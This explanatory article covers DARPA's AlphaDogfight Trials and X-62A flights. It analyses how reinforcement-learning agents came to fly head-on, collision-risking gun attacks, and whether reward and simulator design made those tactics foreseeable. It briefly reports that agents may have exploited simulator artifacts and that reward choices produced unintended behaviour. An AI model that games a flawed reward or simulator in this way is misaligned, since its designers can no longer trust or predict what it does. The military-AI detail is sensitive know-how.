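# Learned air-combat tactics in the AlphaDogfight Trials and the X-62A flights, and whether they could have been foreseen

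## What were the AlphaDogfight Trials and the X-62A flights?

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a series of simulated air battles staged between November 2019 and August 2020 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research agency. Eight teams each built a program to fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close combat. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won with a program that had learned to fight through reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their fights in the same simulator.

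In December 2022, later programs of the same kind moved from simulation to real flight and began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16 with people aboard. In September 2023, the X-62A flew a mock dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

### How a dogfight works

A dogfight is a fight between aircraft within sight of each other. The only weapon allowed in the AlphaDogfight contest was the gun. An F-16's gun is fixed in the airframe and fires forward, so the pilot aims by pointing the whole aircraft. Because bullets take time to arrive, the pilot has to point the nose at where a moving target will be when they reach it.

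*F-16 Combat Aircraft Fundamentals* (U.S. Air Force, 1996) distinguishes three ways of chasing an opponent. In lead pursuit the attacker's nose points ahead of the opponent, in pure pursuit straight at it, and in lag pursuit behind it. Lead pursuit closes the distance by cutting the corner, and the attacker needs it to fire the gun. Lag pursuit temporarily gives up the shot to keep the attacker from coming in too fast and ending up in front of a turning opponent.

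Pilots describe an attacker's position by its aspect angle, measured from the target's tail. Dead astern is 0 degrees and directly in front of the nose is 180, so a "high-aspect" fight begins more or less head-on. Nearly all of a pilot's gun training is for low aspect, behind the opponent, where the attacker has more time to shoot and the opponent's gun points the other way. Two jets flying in the same direction at 400 knots do not close on each other, but nose to nose they close at 800 knots, about 1,350 feet every second. A Navy F/A-18 squadron commander, writing in The War Zone, put the usable gun window in a head-on pass at around three seconds, during which the pilot must also avoid hitting the other aircraft. The Naval Air Training Command, in *Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering* (2016), describes a "control zone", a cone 2,000 to 4,000 feet behind the opponent. A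 defender cannot dislodge an attacker who arrives there with speed and angles under control.

Evenly matched opponents usually have to maneuver for that position. They start by flying toward each other and passing close by, which pilots call the merge. The fight then becomes largely a turning contest. An aircraft with speed *v* and sideways acceleration *a* flies a circle of radius *v*²/*a*, and its nose swings around at *a*/*v* radians per second. At 400 knots and 9 g (nine times the acceleration of gravity), the radius is roughly 480 meters and a full circle takes about 15 seconds. Slowing down shrinks the circle, but a wing can't produce as much lift at low speed, and the F-16 turns best between about 330 and 440 knots. If both aircraft turn across each other's tails, the one that swings its nose around faster tends to win. If one of them reverses, so that they turn nose to nose, the one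 flying the smaller circle has the advantage. A few degrees gained at each merge can eventually put one aircraft behind the other.

All of this is dangerous to practice, so peacetime training rules limit it. The hard deck is a pretend ground, thousands of feet above the real one, and a pilot who drops below it loses the fight. The Navy's rules for student pilots require aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart, prohibit gun attacks from within 45 degrees of the target's nose, and end every gun attack at 1,000 feet. The ban covers head-on gun attacks, also called forward-quarter or high-aspect shots. These are safety rules rather than combat rules, and the Naval Air Training Command warns students that in a real fight, keeping 500 feet from an enemy with forward-firing weapons on a head-on pass may put them within reach of those weapons.

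### How a program learns to fight

RL is easier to understand in a game simpler than a dogfight. Suppose a simulated aircraft can be in a high, middle or low band of altitude, and at each step a program chooses to climb, hold or descend. The program earns 1 point for each step that ends in the middle band and nothing for a step that ends in the high or low band. If it descends from the low band, it drops below the hard deck, loses 10 points and ends the game. Otherwise the game lasts ten steps.

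The band is the state, the choice is the action and the points are the reward. The rule that picks an action for each state is the policy. At first the policy chooses at random, and the aircraft keeps dropping below the deck. After each game the training procedure makes the choices that led to high totals a little more likely and the others a little less likely. Climbing out of the low band and then holding earns 10 points, while descending from the low band leads to a total of minus 10. After enough games the policy settles on descending when high, holding in the middle and climbing when low. The designer wrote only the scoring, and training produced this policy from it.

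With three bands and three actions, anyone can work out the result in advance by hand. For a dogfighting agent, the trained program that flies the aircraft, the state consists of constantly changing positions, speeds and angles, and the actions are movements of the stick, rudder and throttle. No table could list every case, so the policy is a neural network, a very large formula with many settings that training adjusts. It turns the agent's observations into control commands many times during a fight.

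Learning this way takes far more practice than any air force could fly. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the arena that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built for the contest from open-source flight software. It suited RL because it ran one-on-one fights much faster than real time and had fixed rules that a programmer could turn into a reward. Even so, the programs at first kept flying into the ground, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Heron's co-lead Ben Bell recalled that a week before the first trial his team's agents were still "not very good at flying at all", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). Officials spoke of "billions" of simulations for the agents that later flew the X-62A, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for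 CCA Applications*.

### What DARPA wanted

The trials opened a larger DARPA program, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which was meant more to build pilots' trust in AI than to win dogfights. In *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), DARPA said it expected dogfights to be rare in future wars. It chose them because new fighter pilots already learn to trust themselves and their aircraft through dogfighting, and because a dogfight has a clear objective, a measurable outcome and hard physical limits. If pilots came to trust an AI in that setting, they might hand it other tasks.

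Under the plan on DARPA's *ACE* program page, the pilot makes the higher-level decisions, such as overall strategy, target priority and weapon choice, while software handles the details of maneuver and engagement tactics. The pilot becomes a mission commander who directs several uncrewed aircraft from one cockpit. To get there, ACE set out to improve agents' performance in single aircraft and small teams, measure and build pilots' trust in them, extend that performance and trust to larger mixed formations, and build the means for full-scale flight experiments. Testing was to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size jets.

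Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who managed ACE, said the fights would get harder and more realistic only once human pilots trusted the algorithms to handle "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors". That is a demanding standard for a policy that consists of a neural network's settings, and it means predictability was part of what the program promised from the start.

DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials first, as an inexpensive way to reduce the risk. It wanted to know whether a program could learn close air combat at all, and whether companies outside the usual circle of defense contractors could contribute. The eight entrants ranged from Lockheed Martin to a four-person firm, and there was no prize money. In the first two trials, their agents fought opponents built by the Johns Hopkins laboratory, some of them simple scripts and some trained by RL. Later the teams' agents fought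 each other. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek said the goal of the final was to earn "the respect of a fighter pilot".

The final was a narrow test. The human pilot, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school with the call sign Banger, wore a virtual-reality headset and flew one-on-one from neutral starting positions. The simulator did not model bullets in flight. It counted an opponent as being hit when it was inside the other aircraft's weapon engagement zone, a cone ahead of the nose. The agents also had perfect information about both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues list among the contest's unrealistic features. Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator on the broadcast, limited his verdict to "this specific scenario".

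### The aircraft

Javorsek told Fortune (2020) that "we pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone". The X-62A made it possible to test in real flight. It is a two-seat F-16, also known as VISTA, that has been flying since the 1990s and whose controls can imitate those of other aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* reports that engineers checked in 2022 that it could handle like a large drone, a business jet and a simulated F-16. Simulating an F-16 is useful even on an F-16 because individual jets differ slightly, and removing those differences makes results easier to compare.

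An upgrade costing about $15 million added a computer that can host agents from different developers. The person in the front seat loads an agent from a tablet and gives it control by pressing a button, so two quite different agents can fly on the same day. An F-16 instructor pilot with special training on the aircraft sits in the back and can shut the agent off at any moment, returning the jet to its normal controls. The simulation system also disengages automatically if the aircraft leaves a preset "safety sandbox".

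The main dates are these:

- May 2019: DARPA announces ACE and the AlphaDogfight Trials.
- November 2019: the first trial takes place at the Johns Hopkins laboratory. DeMay and colleagues, who organized it, date it to November 19; DARPA later gave October.
- January 2020: the second trial. An extra online round follows in May, after the pandemic delays the final.
- August 18–20, 2020: the final, which DARPA streams to the public. Heron's agent beats the other teams' agents and then Banger, 5-0.
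- December 2022: learned agents fly the X-62A for the first time. Breaking Defense dates the first two flights to December 9. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* counts 12 flights that month, all against simulated opponents.
- September 2023: the X-62A flies its first dogfight against a crewed F-16, after a build-up that brought the ACE total to 21 test flights, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. The public learned of it in April 2024 from DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). By that May, Fortune (2024) reported, about two dozen similar flights had followed.
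- July 2026: DARPA (2026) announces that an agent is flying an F-16 from the VENOM program, which converts ordinary F-16s into test aircraft.

The VENOM flights matter because the X-62A is the only one of its kind, while the VENOM kit lets an agent work the flight controls and sensors of a standard F-16 without changes to the jet's core software. A pilot aboard switches between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use the VENOM jets in a successor program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, for fights beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side.

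### The question of foresight

Much of what people remembered from August 2020 was how Heron's agent fought. It turned straight at its opponents and fired nose to nose, an attack that training rules forbid. The Center for Public Integrity called this "a game plan unimaginable for human pilots", and Mock spoke on the broadcast of "superhuman aiming ability". But AVweb's *AI Beats Human In Mock Dogfights* reported that the result of the final "neither surprised nor concerned observers". That remark is about the score, though, and it is possible to expect a machine to win without knowing how it will do so.

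The head-on gun attack was an emergent tactic, meaning that it arose from training and nobody programmed it, but that doesn't mean nobody could have predicted it. Nobody programs "climb when low" into the three-band game either, yet anyone who reads the scoring can predict it. A spectator in 2020 who knew how pilots train would have expected the agent to work its way behind its opponent, but an engineer who knew exactly what the simulator counted as a hit, and how it penalized an agent for flying at another aircraft, might have predicted the head-on attack.

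Lawyers and safety engineers call a behavior or its effects foreseeable if a reasonable designer, reviewer or commander could have expected them from the information available. Foreseeability is unusually concrete for Heron's agent, because the rules of the game were fixed and anyone on the project could run the simulator. What would someone have had to know or test before the final to foresee how the agent would fight?

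## Which tactics did the winning agents use, and were they new?

Heron's agent, Falco, had turned straight at its opponents since the first day, so by the time it met Banger, anyone who had watched the stream could have predicted its opening move. Whether anyone could have predicted it a year earlier, before training began, depends partly on how unusual the tactic was.

### The final

Eight teams entered: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. On August 18 their agents fought the Johns Hopkins laboratory's own agents. The simplest of these flew straight and level, like a cruise missile. A scripted one recognized the state of the fight and picked a response, and the best had learned by reinforcement learning against copies of itself. On August 19 each team's agent fought every other team's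 agent 20 times, from starting positions that ranged from offensive to defensive. The four highest-scoring teams advanced to a knockout on August 20, in which each match was 20 fights from neutral positions.

In the knockout rounds, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13-2, Heron beat Aurora 17-2, and Heron then beat Lockheed 16-4, according to DeMay and colleagues. The semifinal scores don't add up to 20, presumably because some fights were draws, in which both aircraft survived for 300 simulated seconds. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 wins and 16 losses for Heron against other agents, a 93 percent win rate excluding draws. Heron's five fights against Banger took ten minutes in all.

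### How Falco fought

Each fight started with neither aircraft at an advantage. Falco immediately turned hard toward its opponent, flew at it nose to nose while keeping it inside the weapon engagement zone, and broke away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Most of its fights were short. DeMay and colleagues call its wins over Banger "quick kills at the merge" and credit its success in the tournament to aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks.

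The accuracy was remarkable because the zone was so narrow. An opponent counted as hit only if its center lay within one degree of the attacker's nose, at a range of 500 to 3,000 feet. At 1,000 feet, the attacker had to keep the other aircraft's center inside a circle about 35 feet across. Two jets closing at 800 knots cross the full length of the zone in under two seconds.

Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, gives the most detailed account of how Falco managed this. It quotes Ben Bell, the agent's lead developer, who credited smooth control. Falco issued commands about 10 times a second, while many rivals seemed to issue 50, so it had to commit to a steady path instead of constantly correcting. Typically both aircraft were pointing at each other and doing damage, and Falco gained its lead in the fractions of a second when the opponent's aim slipped. Falco regularly took hits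 in order to land them, and an agent that finished a fight with very little health left still won it outright.

Peacetime training rules forbid nearly every part of this. Falco attacked at aspect angles close to 180 degrees, when the limit for a gunshot is 135, and sometimes passed at 100 feet, when the minimum is 500. The simulator enforced neither rule, and Javorsek said both aircraft, including Banger's, "were violating routinely".

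Pilots keep clear of each other partly to avoid accidents in practice and partly to avoid debris in combat. The Center for Public Integrity notes that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the wreckage and suck metal into the engine. In the simulator, the fight ended when one aircraft's health reached zero, so the winner did not face this risk.

### What Banger tried

Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. In the first four fights he used roughly the maneuvers that F-16 pilots learn, and he lost each time in the early merges. Afterwards he blamed habits formed by years of following training rules, which he said wouldn't apply in a real war. He said he might not be comfortable steering into a possible collision or taking a high-aspect shot, and "the AI would exploit that".

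This is plausible, and it probably put him at a disadvantage. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Lockheed's agent had never learned any safety rules and still lost 16-4 to Falco, mostly in the same first exchange of fire.

Before the fifth fight, Banger said on the broadcast that "the standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working", as The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) reported. He was losing most of his health in the initial turn. He planned to get inside Falco's turn or stay away from its nose. He pulled as much as 9 g at over 500 miles per hour and maneuvered out of plane. This means climbing or diving out of the flat circle of the opponent's turn, which forces the opponent to roll and re-aim before shooting. He also took the fight down to 13,000 feet, and for a while Falco couldn't get its nose low enough to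 hit him.

Banger found a way around the head-on attack and survived the early merges, which he hadn't managed before. But within seconds Falco was on his tail and shot him down from just inside 3,000 feet. This last kill was an ordinary one from behind, the kind that fighter pilots spend most of their gun training on. Banger did not get a shot on Falco in any of the five fights.

Bell thought Banger was also trying to lure Falco into the hard deck. That would have been a good idea a few months earlier, when Heron's agents hit the deck in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had made eliminating those losses its main aim for the final. It isn't clear how much Banger was counting on this, since 13,000 feet is far above the simulator's 1,000-foot deck.

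Banger could learn between fights, while Falco's settings stayed fixed throughout the event. But he had four short fights to learn from, and Falco had trained on at least four billion examples beforehand.

### Lockheed Martin's agent

The runner-up, PHANG-MAN, fought differently, and its designers have published far more about it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that combined three separately trained policies with a fourth that switched among them ten times a second. One of the three tried to reach and hold the control zone behind the opponent. Of the other two, the "aggressive" shooter went for close shots that did the most damage, even if they left it open to a counterattack. The "conservative" shooter tried to keep its opponent in its sights even when each hit was worth little. Both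 shooters attacked from every side, including head-on.

PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school 5-0. Pope and colleagues don't name the pilot, but Javorsek, the program manager, is one of their co-authors. PHANG-MAN took shots from head-on and from the side, and it took advantage whenever the pilot gave up a good position. Heron was therefore not the only agent to shoot head-on, though PHANG-MAN combined this with tactics closer to what an instructor would teach.

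The mixture failed against Falco, which won the final 16-4. The match was closer than the score suggests, because PHANG-MAN was usually shot down in the first nose-to-nose exchange, when Falco was nearly shot down too. PHANG-MAN landed 7 percent more shots over the match, but from farther away, where the simulator awarded less damage. Inside about 800 feet, it tended to stop attacking and set up for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. When PHANG-MAN survived the first exchange, it could generally get into a better position than Falco and hold it.

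Pope and colleagues suspect that their training setup caused this. To give the agent more practice at gun range, they had trained it with aircraft that had ten times the normal health. No single pass decides such a fight, so it makes sense to give up a shot for a better position later. The agent also couldn't see how much health its opponent had left, so it could not tell when one more second of firing would win.

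Bell attributes the result of the match to steadier aim, while Pope's Lockheed team attributes it to distance and timing. The 7 percent figure seems to favor Lockheed's explanation, but it covers whole fights, including the longer ones in which PHANG-MAN got behind Falco and could take its time shooting. It therefore doesn't show who aimed better in the head-on passes, and both explanations could easily be true.

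The Lockheed team also argues that PHANG-MAN would make a better wingman when survival matters and trading fire nose to nose is not an option. The team came second, so it has an interest in saying this. Still, the contest scored only who won a fight, and an agent got no extra credit for putting more weight on its own survival.

### What the simulator left out

Several features of the contest helped the agents, including their perfect information about both aircraft. The organizers tried to give Banger the same information through his headset, which displayed an enlarged outline of the other aircraft, a pointer toward it when it was out of view, and a red flash when he was being hit. But he had to read all this and react by hand, while Falco's network received the data directly as numbers.

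The agents had no real gun, so they never had to decide when to fire. Bell admitted that this made training easier, because there is very little data from which an agent could learn when to do so.

The lack of g-forces in the simulator helped Banger. He could pull 9 g from a chair, but in a real jet he would have had to strain to stay conscious, which an agent would not have to do.

Five fights against one pilot is also a small sample. More basically, a simulation differs from the world in ways its builders may not know about. Javorsek said that an agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that gave it an advantage, and he had noticed "some peculiar behaviors" in the fights. If he was right, some of the tactics that looked new worked by exploiting the simulation software.

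### Three meanings of "emergent"

People may call a tactic emergent because nobody programmed it, because its designers didn't expect it, or because no human expert knew of it. The head-on gun attack fits the first meaning well, but human experts already knew of it.

Nobody programmed the head-on attack, which came out of training. That is a fairly weak claim, because designers can come very close to specifying a tactic without writing it down. Pope and colleagues, for example, rewarded Lockheed's shooters for pointing at the opponent and hitting it, but not for being behind it. They report that since the angle made no difference, the shooters learned to attack from all sides. A careful reader of the reward could have foreseen head-on attacks.

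It is hard to establish whether Heron's engineers would have predicted the nose-to-nose exchange in September 2019, but they certainly knew about it by the final. Janes reported that Heron replayed its agent's flights in an analysis tool and held debriefs with a subcontractor, much as a squadron would, to find problems. After the final, Bell described the exchange as something his team understood well.

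Lockheed had also foreseen this kind of attack and prepared for it, but it misjudged how the match would go. To choose which version of PHANG-MAN to enter, the team ran each candidate through 100 fights against each of three test opponents, picked because they resembled earlier versions of rival teams' agents. Two of the three were Lockheed's own shooters, one aggressive and one conservative. Starting from a mixture of good, bad and neutral positions, the version it entered beat the aggressive shooter 65-16 and the conservative one 62-26, with the rest drawn. Against Falco, starting only from neutral positions, it won 4 fights out of 20.

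PHANG-MAN's retreat at 800 feet was the behavior that most clearly surprised an agent's designers. Pope and colleagues write that they had "inadvertently" trained the agent to give away near victories. The retreat was as emergent as Falco's attack but attracted much less attention because PHANG-MAN lost.

Pilots already had a name for the machine's high-aspect gunshot and a rule against it, so the Center for Public Integrity's phrase "unimaginable for human pilots" is wrong to imply that the machine found something no pilot knew. Banger recognized the shot and could imagine a use for it. If he had an autonomous aircraft with him in combat, he said, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot on the enemy."

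Pilots had good reasons to avoid the head-on shot. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual aim of maneuvering in a dogfight as reaching a position that allows firing "with minimal exposure to return fire". A head-on attack gives the opponent the same shot at the same moment. It also risks a collision, and a person has only a few seconds to aim. Falco could aim well enough to come out ahead in the exchange, and it had no life to lose. Its success was a real discovery, though a smaller one than a new tactic, because pilots may not have known how well the attack would work for such an opponent, at least in a simulator that left out bullets and debris.

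### An earlier machine that invented maneuvers

The claim of novelty is stronger for a system about twenty years older. In the 1990s, researchers looked for new ways of fighting in the X-31, an experimental aircraft that could keep maneuvering after its wings had stalled, at angles where a normal fighter falls out of control. They used a learning classifier system, a collection of if-then rules that a program improves by trial and error. The program flew simulated one-on-one fights, and a genetic algorithm produced new rules to try by combining and varying the more successful ones (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2000, *Classifier systems in combat*).

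The resulting maneuvers let the X-31 use its unusual abilities to beat a conventional fighter, and they impressed the test pilots who looked at them. Nobody had programmed the maneuvers, and the project's purpose was to find ones that pilots had not thought of. The researchers expected novelty without knowing what form it would take. There was also more room for it than in an F-16 gunfight, because pilots had far less experience fighting beyond the stall. But the researchers did have a precedent, since in 1993 an X-31 had flown the Herbst maneuver, a quick reversal of direction at a very steep angle to the airflow.

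The test pilots objected that the X-31's opponent followed a fixed strategy. A maneuver that beats an opponent who never adapts may be useless against one who does. Smith and colleagues responded by letting both aircraft learn at once, an approach they continued in *Two-Sided, Genetics-Based Learning to Discover Novel Fighter Combat Maneuvers* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2001). Both sides developed interesting strategies in the 2000 experiments, but the strategies were harder to judge because of what biologists call the Red Queen effect. If both sides keep improving, the score between them may not change, and a change doesn't show whether one side has improved in general or only found the other's current weakness.

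Heron had a milder version of the same problem. Falco earned its 213-16 record against other programs built for the same simulator, under the same scoring. Banger was the only opponent who had learned to fight anywhere else, and after only four defeats he found a way past Falco's opening attack.

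## Why did training produce those tactics?

Falco's head-on attack would have been reckless in a real aircraft, but it was worth the risk under the contest's rules. Anyone could have calculated from the simulator's damage rule that one well-aimed pass was enough, or nearly enough, to win a fight. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because Lockheed Martin's agent learned under it too and still tended to turn away just when staying would have helped it most. Much of the contrast probably comes from differences in how the two teams trained their agents.

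### The damage rule

Each aircraft began a fight with a health of 1 and lost when its health reached 0. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat*, an earlier paper on Lockheed's agent, give the rule for gun damage. While an aircraft was inside its opponent's weapon engagement zone, at a distance of *d* feet, it lost health at a rate of

(3000 − *d*) / 2500 per second

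for any *d* from 500 to 3,000. At all other distances it lost nothing. The rate is 0 at the far edge of the zone, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 1 at the near edge. An attacker that held its aim at 2,500 feet needed five seconds to destroy an undamaged opponent, and at 1,000 feet it needed one and a quarter.

In this formula, damage depended only on distance once the nose was on target, so hits from the front did as much damage as hits from behind. Ammunition was also unlimited.

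Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other, closing at *v* feet per second, and one of them keeps perfect aim throughout. It crosses the zone in 2500/*v* seconds. The damage rate climbs evenly from 0 to 1, so it averages 0.5, and the total damage is 1250/*v*. One pass therefore kills if *v* is below 1,250 feet per second, or about 740 knots.

That is 370 knots for each aircraft, and the F-16 turns best between about 330 and 440. If both fly at 330 knots, a perfect pass does 1.12 damage, more than enough to kill. If both fly at 440, it does 0.84 and nearly kills the opponent. No agent aims perfectly, and speeds change during a pass, so these are upper limits. Still, a fight that could last 300 seconds might be nearly over after the first two seconds of shooting.

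Half of the damage comes late in the pass, as the range closes from about 1,230 feet to 500 feet in roughly 0.6 seconds, so an agent that turns away early gives up the most valuable part.

The same rule explains the near misses. Two aircraft closing at 1,250 feet per second are 0.4 seconds from meeting when they reach the inner edge of the zone. In that time, even an instant 9 g turn moves an aircraft only about 23 feet to the side. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) described passes within 100 feet of a collision, which were nearly unavoidable for an agent that collected all the available damage.

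### What a narrow win was worth

In a head-on pass, both aircraft can shoot. Suppose Falco keeps its opponent in the cone 95 percent of the time and the opponent manages 90 percent, with the lapses spread evenly. By the time Falco has done 1.0 damage, it has taken 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. It wins with 5 percent of its health left, which the contest counted as a full win. If Falco's edge in aim is consistent, it keeps winning these exchanges, though only narrowly. This fits the final against Lockheed, in which Falco usually finished with little health.

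Nothing in the scoring seems to have discouraged a collision, and debris carried no penalty either. Pope and colleagues list the ways a fight could end: an aircraft lost all its health to gun damage, an aircraft dropped below the 1,000-foot hard deck, or the 300 seconds ran out. Collisions aren't on the list. The list may be incomplete, but it fits with Aviation Week's report that the simulation left out the safety bubble pilots keep around each aircraft.

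The reward that came with the simulator also favored early kills. It was the damage to the opponent, averaged over the full 300 seconds, and it fell to zero if the agent was destroyed. Lesser damage to the agent had no effect on it. If the opponent's damage stays at its maximum after a kill, an agent that wins after 10 seconds earns about 0.97, and one that wins after two minutes earns 0.6. But teams could write their own rewards, and Heron and Lockheed did.

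Bell, Falco's lead developer, said his team's agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and limiting its own risk. "If the agent sees a 51% chance of scoring a kill", he explained in Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, it will take that chance. Suppose a loss counts *w* times as much as a kill, and the alternative is a draw worth nothing. An agent should then accept the exchange only when its chance of winning is above *w*/(1 + *w*). With equal weights (*w* = 1), the threshold is 50 percent. For a pilot who minds dying ten times as much as they want the kill, it is 91 percent, and most pilots presumably set *w* well above ten.

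The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* suggests that an AI would give no weight to self-preservation as it approached the merge. That is half right, since by Bell's account Falco learned to avoid being shot but had no apparent reason to avoid flying into the other aircraft. Bell also said that Heron could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own safety.

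### How Heron trained Falco

Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, described the training a few weeks after the final in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020). He said the reward depended mainly on the angle between Falco's nose and its target and the distance between them, plus "some other things built off of that". The same angle and distance determine gun damage. Darcey did not mention any reward for being behind the opponent.

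Heron first used soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Lockheed also used. It rewards an agent for varying its actions as well as for scoring, so the agent keeps exploring. Heron's results stopped improving, and after many experiments the team decided that the algorithm was the cause. In February or March 2020 it switched to proximal policy optimization, which changes the policy only a little at each update, and more or less restarted the training.

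Heron trained Falco in a league, a pool of varied opponents to practice against. Bell told Aviation Week that the pool held 102 agents with different rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Bell credited this variety for Falco's ability to beat any opponent it met. The Johns Hopkins laboratory had trained its own best agent more narrowly, against earlier copies of itself. A new copy joined these opponents once the agent won often enough, and the software mostly chose opponents of similar skill.

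Darcey also had a theory of how the head-on attack arose. As training went on, all the agents in the league became good at the turning fight that pilots learn, so it became hard to get a steady shot from behind, and more and more fights ended in draws. Some agents then found that they could start with a head-on shot and, if the opponent avoided it, maneuver for another. Heron kept these agents because they won more.

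An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. If two evenly matched agents fight conventionally, each might win 10 percent of the time and draw the other 80. An agent that forces a head-on exchange and aims slightly better might win 60 percent and lose 40. It loses four times as often as a conventional agent but wins six times as often, so a league that promotes agents with high win rates will promote it. A squadron commander would probably prefer a pilot who fights conventionally, because that pilot loses only 10 percent of the time.

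Darcey offered this account as what his team thinks happened, and it may be too neat. But it explains why Falco would prefer the head-on shot to the safer shot from behind, which the damage rule alone does not. Against weak opponents the shot from behind is better, because it does the same damage and draws no return fire. It becomes less useful as opponents get better at preventing it. Darcey noted that Falco could still turn with Lockheed's agent or Banger and get behind them when they avoided the nose-to-nose pass.

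Falco had an enormous amount of practice, though reports have garbled the figure. The usual one is at least four billion training examples, which Aviation Week described as billions of dogfights. Darcey thought each example was a tenth of a second of flight, which would make four billion examples about 13 years. But he put Falco's total experience at 31 years, so one of the figures is wrong or four billion is a low estimate. Either way, no fight lasted more than 300 seconds, so there were at least 1.3 million fights and probably many times that. There can't have been billions unless the typical fight ended within a second.

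Heron used this practice to teach handling first. Darcey said the team wanted agents that could fly the aircraft expertly before they learned to recognize opportunities. Falco's slow command rate served the same purpose because, as Bell said, it required Falco to know its path for the next three seconds. A head-on pass at 1,250 feet per second takes about two seconds, so Falco presumably had to line up its attack before the opponent entered the zone.

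None of this means that Heron foresaw the tactic. The team took the name Falco from a wingman in the *Star Fox* video games when it was pitching to DARPA. Darcey said of that time, "we didn't know ahead of time that that was the behavior that would emerge". This is Heron's own account, but the company had little reason to understate its foresight.

### What Lockheed rewarded

Lockheed put far more of its designers' knowledge into PHANG-MAN's rewards. Each of the three low-level policies, the control-zone policy and the two shooters, could fly a whole fight alone. They received the same information and had networks of the same shape, and each issued 50 commands a second. They differed in their practice positions and in their rewards, which Lockheed assembled from these parts:

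| Reward term | What earned or cost points | Control zone | Shooters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | Earned for being behind the opponent and pointing at it; cost for the reverse | Yes | No |
| Track angle | Cost for any angle between the nose and the opponent, from any position | No | Yes |
| Closure | Earned for closing in while chasing; cost for letting a chaser close in | Yes | No |
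| Hitting | Earned for having the opponent in the gun's range and aim | Yes | Yes |
| Being hit | Cost for being in the opponent's | Yes | Yes |
| Hard deck | Cost for flying too low | Yes | Yes |
| Too close | Cost for getting too near from behind and risking an overshoot | Yes | No |

Retired fighter pilots advised on the control-zone reward, which resembles textbook fighter tactics. Neither shooter's reward has a term for the angle off the opponent's tail. The aggressive shooter earned more for hits at close range, where the simulator also assigned more damage. The conservative shooter's reward weighted hitting at 3 and being hit at −3, regardless of distance.

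The shooters still had some reason to attack from behind. When the conservative shooter is nose to nose with an equally good shot, its gains and losses cancel out, while from behind it only gains. But getting there takes time, and the shooter has to turn its nose away, which loses points at every step.

The discount factor, a setting that makes later rewards count for less, strongly favored early shots. Lockheed set it to 0.99, so a reward loses 1 percent of its value with each step of delay, and there are 50 steps a second. An F-16 takes about seven and a half seconds, or 375 steps, to make half a turn at full g, and 0.99 to the power of 375 is about 0.02. The same shot taken from behind half a turn later would therefore be worth about 2 percent as much as a shot taken now. This calculation isn't in the Lockheed papers, but it suggests that the shooters would attack from almost any side,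 including head-on, even with a modest bonus for being behind.

The selector, the fourth policy that switched among these three, used the same discount factor but acted only ten times a second, so the shot half a turn later kept about 47 percent of its value for the selector. This gave it a much stronger incentive to wait than the shooters had. Pope and colleagues found that it also learned to vary its mix of policies by opponent, using a very different mix against a copy of itself than against an agent that moved at random.

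### What happened without the extra rewards

Heron and Lockheed both used reward shaping, in which designers add intermediate rewards so that an agent doesn't have to learn from wins and losses alone. To test what the shaping contributed, Lockheed trained a version of PHANG-MAN, number 10 in the paper, whose selector earned points only for hitting and lost them only for being hit. This version flew the same 300 test fights that Lockheed used to choose its entry.

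| Version | Selector's reward | Wins | Losses | Draws | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9b (entered in the final) | Gun terms plus shaping | 191 | 57 | 52 | 134 |
| 10 | Gun terms only | 150 | 59 | 91 | 91 |
| 11a | Gun terms, track angle, hard deck | 179 | 60 | 61 | 119 |
| 11b | Same, one more day of training | 184 | 58 | 58 | 126 |

The agent lost about as many fights in every row. Without shaping, it won fewer fights and drew more, so it defended itself about as well as before but attacked less successfully. This makes sense if hits are rare early in training, because an agent that earns nothing for pointing roughly at its opponent gets little feedback on how to start an attack.

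The comparison is imperfect because version 10 had a control-zone policy with four weeks of training, against three weeks for version 9b, though the extra week should have helped version 10 if anything. Versions 11a and 11b are better matches because they used the same low-level policies as version 10, though they practiced from a somewhat different mix of starting positions. The gaps to them are 28 and 35, rather than 43. The scores are also noisy, since version 9a, which differed from 9b only in having a day less training, scored 116. Shaping probably helped, but we can't tell exactly how much from these numbers.

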